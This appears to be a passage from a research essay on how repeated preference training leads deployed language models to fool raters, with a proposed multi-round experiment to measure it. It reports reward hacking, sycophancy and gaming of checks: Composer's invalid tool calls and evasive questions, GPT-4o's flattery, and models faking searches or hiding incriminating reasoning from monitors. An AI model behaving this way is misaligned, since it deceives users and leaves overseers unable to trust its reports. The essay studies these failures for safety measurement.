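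Meta also describes a surge in emoji in versions 11 and 12 that made replies seem formulaic. It responded by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and reports that emoji use returned to normal. The size of the surge is unclear because the paper's appendix lists emoji in 16.7% of version 12's responses, less than the 20.2% for version 10 and the 22.7% for version 8. The text and the appendix also give different figures for needless refusals on user traffic, which fell from over 20% to under 5% in the text and from 48.8% to 20.4% in the appendix.

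After the failure, Meta set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large difference between the win rates on user and internal prompts as a warning. The paper says that later versions stayed within these limits and that engagement recovered. But version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts, and version 11 had already reached 66.5% before the failure, and both were among the most successful versions. The difference between the two win rates better distinguishes the failed version, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other. Still, a single failure isn't enough to establish either rule.

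If the live test compared version 13 with version 12, part of the 19.4% gain in depth made up for the earlier loss, and the net gain over version 11 was about 16%.

It's less clear whether version 12 exploited an error in the reward model alone or one that annotators shared. Meta had annotators compare whole versions only before the launch, so there is no report of whether they would have preferred version 12 to version 11. If they would have liked the extra emoji, only the live test revealed the error. The change to the annotation guidelines suggests that annotators' judgments were at least part of the problem.

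Other repairs support the view that new labels correct visible faults. The reward model favored English responses to Hindi prompts, so Meta collected extra preference pairs and added examples of failures from live traffic. On a deliberately hard test set, the share of responses in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The characters also overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". Meta used a program to clean these phrases out of the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement learning prompts, which reduced their use in live traffic by 60%.

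All of this evidence concerns engagement rather than correctness. A character that invents a historical anecdote may hold a user's attention better than one that admits to not knowing, and both the annotators and the live test would then favor the invention. The closest thing to an accuracy check is a set of standard benchmarks. Scores on a general knowledge test rose from 79.5% for version 7 to 84.5% for version 14, while scores on one programming test fell from 70.0% for version 8 to 55.8% for version 14. These scores don't measure how many false statements the model makes in conversation or how many users believe them. The CharacterFlywheel record can therefore show exploits that were noticed and repaired, but not exploits that went undetected.

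### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Meta's live test revealed a fault that the reward model had missed, but a live test at OpenAI in April 2025 failed to reveal one in an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

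OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks an update made its model more sycophantic. Training combines weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

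A hypothetical calculation shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose that endorsing a user's bad plan lowers the primary signal by 0.2 points and raises the new one by 0.6. If the new signal has 15% of the total weight, endorsement changes the reward by $0.85\times(-0.2)+0.15\times0.6=-0.08$, so training discourages it. If a second change shifts another 15% of the weight, endorsement changes the reward by $0.70\times(-0.2)+0.30\times0.6=+0.04$, so training encourages it. Training would still discourage endorsement after either change alone, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

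OpenAI's release checks didn't stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but those who raised concerns about tone and style didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favorable results over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

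OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing that training had increased. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a policy that had learned to win thumbs-up would be expected to do well. Meta's test was more likely to expose version 12 because it measured product use, while the main reward came from annotators' preferences.

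In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, according to a passage quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A user may like one compliment but be put off by the twentieth. The user's reaction to a single message can't show this, and a short test may not either.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the clearest public case of a deployed model winning approval for worse responses. But it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became and no results with that signal removed. It also provides little evidence about the effect of repetition. GPT-4o had gone through five major updates in about a year, but it became more sycophantic after a change in what training rewarded, not after another round with the same reward.

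OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

### Training directly on users' reactions

Meta's study of Love reactions provides some of the figures missing from the GPT-4o account, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight on user feedback between training runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million Meta AI responses, a tenth of which had received a Love reaction. They then used it with two existing reward models, for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each of the three resulting policies answered at least a million live prompts.

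| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The aggressive policy learned to exploit this by saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye on almost every turn. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

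But farewells explain little of the gain in hearts. If an extra 2.1% of responses contained "bye" and each doubled its chance of a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. The policies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The change in tone is harder to classify as exploitation than the goodbyes are, because a warmer reply may be what a lonely user wants.

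Users rewarded the aggressive policy most, but annotators would probably have liked it slightly less than the baseline. Han and colleagues describe its loss in helpfulness score as 16%, but a percentage means little on a Bradley-Terry scale because the zero point is arbitrary. The difference of 0.25 points is more informative. For a single pair of responses with that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 56% chance that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response.

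The heart predictor stayed fairly accurate under optimization. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate policy and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the live results' margins of error. Much of the problem therefore lay in the hearts users gave, the equivalent of rater error, and a better predictor of hearts would not have solved it.

The most important finding about rater-fooling is in the paper's appendix. Users gave hearts to factual answers that they perceived as correct, and the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. They didn't measure the factual accuracy of the three policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra hearts came with more false answers.

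Lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 stopped the repeated goodbyes, but the moderate policy still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but leave this to future work. They ran the optimization once per policy, so they don't show whether the next reward model, trained on hearts collected from the new policies, would have penalized needless goodbyes.

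### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer, repeats its training far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of live interactions, converts users' behavior into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from the same model that is being trained, or nearly the same one. This avoids most of the staleness that Meta measured between monthly batches.

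In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Replies also came 10.3% faster.

The same loop taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, which Composer often needs to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

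In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which looked polite. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose that a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being good then has an expected reward of $0.3-0.7=-0.4$, so asking a question is the better choice even if the request was clear. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward function until the share stabilized.

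Both exploits took advantage of errors in the rules that turned behavior into rewards, and even careful judgment by users would not have corrected those errors. Neither exploit depended on fooling a user into accepting wrong code. A programmer who asks for a repair and gets an unnecessary question can see what happened.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploitation more likely but also harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will notice a model that games its reward, so each exploit effectively becomes a bug report. This argument is convincing for faults that get in the way of the work, but less so for a rare security flaw. Composer receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, and a flawed edit that nobody has questioned by then looks the same as a good one. The company expects clearer feedback as its agents take on longer tasks, since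 users will then judge a finished result.

### A habit that spread from one model to the next

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that persisted even though users and staff could easily see it. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The pattern grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4 and again with GPT-5.5.

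OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI also compared training outputs for the same problem with and without words for such creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style favored outputs that contained these words.

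OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that setting. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training examples for later models. Starting again from a base model doesn't remove a habit if the new training data contains examples of it.

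OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against the habit to its coding tool.

The reward in this case was for a writing style, OpenAI doesn't say that it came from human preferences, and the words were harmless. But the case shows how slowly a company may correct even a conspicuous habit when each instance looks innocent. A rater has little reason to object to one goblin in one answer, and the problem became apparent only when somebody counted them. Plausible false claims are also hard to object to one answer at a time, and searching for a single word won't find them.

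### What system cards measure

Developers also publish safety measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began measuring sycophancy and training against it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were less common from the main GPT-5 model than from the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

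These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the test used a similar scoring method, a model could do well on it partly by learning which kinds of flattery the method misses. The live measurement is stronger evidence because it used a random sample of actual responses, though OpenAI called it preliminary and reported only the relative change.

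The card also gives rates of deception, meaning responses that misrepresent what the model did or thought. OpenAI says models can learn to trick fallible graders because a successful trick earns a high reward. When testers removed the images from questions about images, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure on similar tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on tasks unlike these. The rates also come from impossible tasks, which are a small part of normal use.

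Some of this misbehavior was unrelated to human approval. OpenAI traced most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior at deployment to a bug that rewarded superficial use of a web tool, according to a passage that forum user Jayjader quotes. The model had learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

More recent cards report progress without identifying its cause. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The caveat matters because a model can score well on a flattery test by being discouraging, which may be no more accurate than flattery.

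OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates on challenging prompts should not be taken as error rates in ordinary use. The company built those tests from conversations where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. Such a test can show whether a new model handles known problems better than the last one, but a model that fails 10% of the test could fail in only a tiny share of ordinary conversations.

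None of these figures measures how much preference training contributed. That would require comparing models before and after the preference stage, or with and without a particular reward, as Han and colleagues did for hearts. The GPT-5 card comes closer to answering the other half of the question because it reports factual errors on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. The main GPT-5 model produced 44% fewer responses with at least one major error than GPT-4o did. The automated checker agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. But the factuality results don't measure whether users approved of the responses that contained errors, so they can't provide a false positive rate.

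### Why the published cases give no rate

Every exploit described here left a trace that somebody could count or notice. Meta saw engagement fall, Cursor saw fewer edits, and OpenAI saw users' feedback turn against an update and later searched for particular words. Suppose a company catches 90% of visible exploits and 5% of hidden ones. If 20 of each occur, it will find 18 visible exploits and one hidden one, so hidden exploits will look rare in its public record even though they were as common as visible ones.

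Companies also choose what to publish. Hundreds of millions of people could have seen the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI had reason to explain it. A company has no such reason to disclose a fault it catches before release, and it can leave out embarrassing results. The company that sells Cursor published its account on its own blog, and each exploit it describes comes with a successful fix. Some of this selection instead makes exploitation look more common, because dramatic failures attract more reports than uneventful updates.

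Most of the accounts also don't give enough information to calculate a failure rate. Cursor doesn't say how many of its checkpoints learned to avoid risky edits, and OpenAI doesn't say how many candidate updates it rejected. CharacterFlywheel is an exception, reporting one clear failure in eight public releases. Even if those releases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.3% to 53%. The rate would also cover only failures that reduce engagement in one company's entertainment product.

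The accounts are nevertheless strong evidence that exploitation persists outside the laboratory. It appeared in 70-billion-parameter policies at Meta, in a model that Cursor updates several times a day and in ChatGPT, despite fresh data and professional testing. They are weaker evidence about whether exploitation is becoming more or less common, because companies' ability to catch it also changes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company monitors for misbehavior. Fewer reported exploits in future models could mean that exploitation is rarer or that companies are catching less of it.

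## How to measure rater-fooling from one round to the next

To measure how often a model fools its raters, researchers need a rater's verdict and a verified answer for the same output. To find out whether repeated training changes that rate, they need to collect both under the same conditions for several versions of the model. Companies usually publish other measures, which can change between rounds for reasons unrelated to rater-fooling.

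### What the common measures miss

Suppose that raters judge 100 outputs from each of two versions, and that half of each version's outputs are correct.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 30 | 40 |
| Correct and rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong and approved | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong and rejected | 40 | 30 |

Approval rises from 40% to 60%, although correctness hasn't changed. The raters' error rate stays at 30%, because per 100 outputs they accept ten more wrong ones but reject ten fewer correct ones. Their false positive rate, however, doubles from 20% to 40%.

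Even the false positive rate doesn't explain why raters accepted more of the newer version's incorrect outputs. They also accepted more of its correct outputs, 80% compared with 60% for the older version, and were as good as before at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If the same raters judged both versions in random order, without knowing which was which, something about the newer outputs must have appealed to them. But if different people judged the versions six months apart, the second group may just have been more lenient.

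| Measure | What it misses over several rounds | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Retrained reward models don't share a scale, and a higher score may come from exploiting errors | Scores for all versions from one reward model kept out of training |
| Win rate against the previous version | Total change since the start, and any change in correctness | Win rate against a fixed model, and correctness |
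| Human approval | Whether the extra approved outputs are correct | Share of all outputs that are wrong and approved |
| Error rate | A shift from rejecting correct outputs to accepting wrong ones | Both kinds of mistake separately |
| False positive rate | How many errors remain, and whether they are the same errors as before | The same rate on questions that both versions get wrong |

### Small wins against a moving baseline

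Comparing each version only with the one before it makes the total change hard to see. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up. If every version beats its predecessor with probability $p$, then after $k$ rounds the newest version beats the original with probability $P_k$, where

$$\log\frac{P_k}{1-P_k}=k\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If each version wins 51.5% of comparisons with the previous one, the version after 20 rounds wins 77% of comparisons with the original. This can happen without the answers getting better, since raters may just like each version's tone slightly more than the last.

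Correctness can fall even when raters prefer each new version to the last. Suppose that each round's extra polish adds 0.08 to the log-odds that raters prefer the new version, and that a correct answer adds 2 compared with a wrong one. Suppose also that the policy gets one more question in 100 wrong each round. Each version then wins 51.6% of comparisons with its predecessor. After 20 rounds, the newest version wins 75% of comparisons with the original but answers 20 fewer questions in 100 correctly.

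Moving and fixed baselines gave different results for Meta's chat characters. Before the public launch, annotators preferred each new version to the previous one only 51.3% of the time on average. Against a fixed model, GPT-4o, Nie and colleagues report that the characters' win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Four steps at 51.3% would have raised it only to 42.4%, so adding up the small gains between versions gives at best a rough estimate of the total gain.

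Preference rose without a general gain in correctness. Most benchmark scores were stable or improved somewhat before the launch. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built on, a drop that couldn't have been detected from the win rates alone.

A fixed baseline also makes change easier to detect. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing a 51.5% win rate from 50% takes about 8,700 comparisons, while distinguishing 77% from 50% takes about 25. But once a policy beats the baseline almost every time, further changes barely show in the win rate, so a long project needs several fixed models of different strengths.

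### Fewer easy errors or more convincing ones

As in the toy model of repeated approval, the false positive rate can rise just because training has removed easy errors. Suppose a policy's answers to 100 questions include 30 easy errors, of which raters accept 10%, and 10 hard ones, of which they accept 80%. If the next version fixes 25 of the easy errors and changes nothing else, the rate rises from 27.5% to 57%.

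Restricting the comparison to questions that both versions get wrong removes this effect. In the example, 15 questions qualify, and the rate on them is 57% for both versions. Wen and colleagues drew 100 questions that both policies got wrong, 100 that both got right, and 50 on which they differed. They then reweighted the judgments to estimate approval and error rates for ordinary outputs.

Restricting the comparison to questions that both versions get wrong leaves out errors that training fixed and new errors it introduced, such as a popular misconception that the policy has learned to repeat. Researchers should therefore also report the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved by raters.

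Two versions of a model can also make different mistakes on the same question. The older version's program may crash at once, while the newer version's program fails only on rare inputs. Raters would accept the newer program more often because its mistake is harder to find, even if its code is no more persuasive. After many rounds, few questions remain that every version gets wrong, and those are unusually hard.

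Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, matched questions differently. They generated up to 128 solutions to each math problem and showed raters at most one correct and one incorrect solution from each version, so they could compare wrong solutions even to problems that a policy usually solves. They had to drop the problems with only correct or only incorrect solutions, about a third in each round. The method also gives rare errors the same weight as common ones, so it measures how convincing the errors are but not how often users would encounter them.

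### How many judgments are enough

For two versions with false positive rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, whose average is $\bar p$, the number of wrong outputs needed from each is about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The constants correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

| Change in false positive rate | Wrong outputs needed per version |
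|---|---|
| 30% to 32% | 8,400 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,380 |
| 30% to 40% | 360 |
| 29.6% to 47.9% (the 2024 programming result) | 110 |

These numbers cover only wrong outputs. Raters who saw no correct outputs might learn to reject everything, so an audit should include about as many correct outputs as wrong ones. This doubles the number of judgments, so detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 2,760 judgments per version.

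The 2024 experiment compared about 100 wrong outputs per version, which was roughly enough to detect the large effect it found. It would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. So when a small study finds no change between two rounds, the rate could still be rising slowly.

Suppose the rate rises by two points per round for five rounds, from 30% to 40%. Detecting the rise between neighboring versions would take 8,400 wrong outputs from each version, but detecting the total rise would take 360 from each. Researchers should therefore plan to compare the first version with the last, and use the versions between to see how the rate changed along the way. Testing every step separately also produces false positives. Over 20 rounds with no real change, the chance of at least one significant result is roughly 60%.

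The formula treats judgments as independent, but one gullible rater can account for many false positives. It helps to recruit more raters instead of collecting more judgments from each, and to have every rater judge all the versions.

The order in which raters judge the rounds matters too. In a pilot study, Kirchner and colleagues had ten raters start with solutions from the earliest round and work forward over a month. The researchers later suspected that practice or fatigue had affected the results. In their main study, they assigned solutions at random, limited each rater to four hours and didn't tell raters whether their judgments were right.

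### The closest multi-round studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model for two or more rounds on real human labels and then checked whether the answers that raters approved were correct. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest. In that study, ten AI agents each had six days to train the same 30-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. People at a conference and online then asked questions and voted for one of two anonymous answers. Each agent received the 213 to 276 votes on its own model's answers and had three more days to improve the model, after which people voted again. The experiment therefore included two rounds of voting but only one round of training on those votes.

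NVIDIA's assistant, built on the same base model, was the fixed reference in both stages. After adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten models moved closer to its rating in the second stage, and the median gain was 28 rating points. On 12 capability benchmarks, the median change was 2 points on a scale where the base model scores 0 and NVIDIA's assistant scores 100. Gains in votes and gains on benchmarks showed no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.19), though with ten models even a correlation of 0.6 could be chance.

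Eight gains in ten comparisons are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. A 28-point gain raises a model's expected share of votes against a previously equal opponent only from 50% to 54%. All ten comparisons also depend on the same NVIDIA reference, so if the second group of voters happened to like its answers less, every model would seem to have improved.

The study shows how feedback can push training toward style. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write longer answers. The model that improved most raised its median answer length from 61 to 508 tokens. It gained 172 rating points but only 4 points on benchmarks. Some of its early answers were probably too short to be useful, so part of the rating gain may be real.

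Another model gained 68 rating points while its benchmark score fell by 18. Much of that fall came from formatting, since most of its answers to one science test no longer ended with the line that the scoring program reads. Scores from an automatic correctness check can therefore also change between rounds for reasons other than correctness.

Huang and colleagues measured correctness on benchmark questions, not on the questions people voted on, so they can't calculate a false positive rate. About a quarter of the first-stage questions asked for facts or mathematics, and someone could have checked those answers. Checking them would have covered only about 320 votes across 11 models, too few to detect anything but a very large change.

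Kirchner and colleagues compared human judgments with known answers over several rounds, but they didn't train on human labels. In each round, they trained a small model, the verifier, on known answers to grade-school math problems. They then rewarded a larger policy for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the main study, 75 raters made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds per solution. They judged solutions from later rounds more accurately and more quickly. When the team rewarded only correct final answers, raters became less accurate as training went on, because the solutions became hard to follow.

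So when someone knows the right answers, repeated training can make outputs easier to check. The same policy learned to write wrong solutions when told to, and raters in the pilot study became worse at catching them. Neither result shows what happens when the labels come from people who can be fooled.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A direct test would train three copies of one policy for five rounds each, with the same number of labels in total:

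- In the fixed arm, ordinary raters label 10,000 pairs of the starting policy's responses. The reward model learns from these once and never changes.
- In the ordinary arm, similar raters label 2,000 new pairs in each round, and the researchers retrain the reward model on all the pairs so far.
- In the informed arm, raters also label 2,000 new pairs per round, but they have ten minutes instead of three and can search the source text.

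The task could be questions about long passages. The policy and the reward model must both be given the whole passage, because Chandna and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near chance when they weren't. Each round starts from the previous round's policy, so that habits can build up. Training in each round stops before the policy collapses, since Wolf and colleagues found that a collapsed policy rarely recovers. The researchers keep the verified answers out of training and don't use them to choose when to stop.

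After the last round, a separate panel of people who have not labeled training data judges outputs from all versions in mixed order, with the same time limit as the ordinary raters. The researchers compare the panel's verdicts with the verified answers. They also need to check in every round that the informed raters are more accurate, because such help can become less useful as raters gain practice.

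| If this is true | Fixed arm | Ordinary arm | Informed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error is the main problem | The panel's approval rises, then falls as strange outputs appear | Correctness rises, and the panel accepts shared errors no more often | About the same as the ordinary arm |
| Training removes only the errors that raters notice | Some noticeable errors remain | The overall false positive rate rises but stays level on shared errors | The same pattern, with fewer errors left |
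| Raters' mistakes build up over rounds | Rater-fooling rises at first, then levels off as the reward model becomes stale | The false positive rate on shared errors and the share of outputs wrong and approved both keep rising | A smaller rise, or a fall |

If rater-fooling rose equally in the ordinary and informed arms, the extra time and search tools probably didn't help with the errors that mattered. If it rose only in the fixed arm, that would mean fresh labels prevent the problem, at least for this task.

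The label count is modest but realistic, since Asghari and colleagues saw large improvements with fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, as did Wolf and colleagues. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct three-minute reading judgment and up to $9 for each ten-minute programming judgment. If each of the 15 rounds needs as much computing as one of Chandna and colleagues' corrected runs, all 15 will take 576 GPU-hours in total.

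| Item | Quantity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the fixed and ordinary arms | 20,000 at $3 | $60,000 |
| Labels for the informed arm | 10,000 at $9 | $90,000 |
| Audit of the starting policy and three final policies | 11,040 judgments at $3 | $33,000 |
| Smaller audits of rounds 1 to 4 in each arm | 8,640 judgments at $3 | $26,000 |
| Computing | 8,640 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 | $17,000 |
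| Total | | $226,000 |

The main audits could detect a five-point rise from 30%, and the smaller ones could detect a ten-point rise. The estimate leaves out staff, recruitment and raters who fail the screening. The audit also needs about 6,900 questions with verified answers to find 1,380 shared errors, if the first and last versions get the same fifth of the questions wrong. Generating several answers to each question would reduce that number.

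One run per arm also can't show whether a difference came from the labels or from chance in training. Simulated runs are cheap to repeat, but with human raters each repetition needs new labels because the policy writes different responses. Three repetitions would cost about $680,000 and use 90,000 training labels, about 6% as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. A large AI company could easily afford this, but most academic groups could not.

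A smaller version, with one run each of only the fixed and ordinary arms and a final audit, would cost about $96,000. It would show whether a large difference between fixed and fresh labels is plausible. Five rounds may still be too few to reveal slow changes. Even the full audit would probably miss a rise of half a point per round, which would add up to 7.5 points over 15 rounds.
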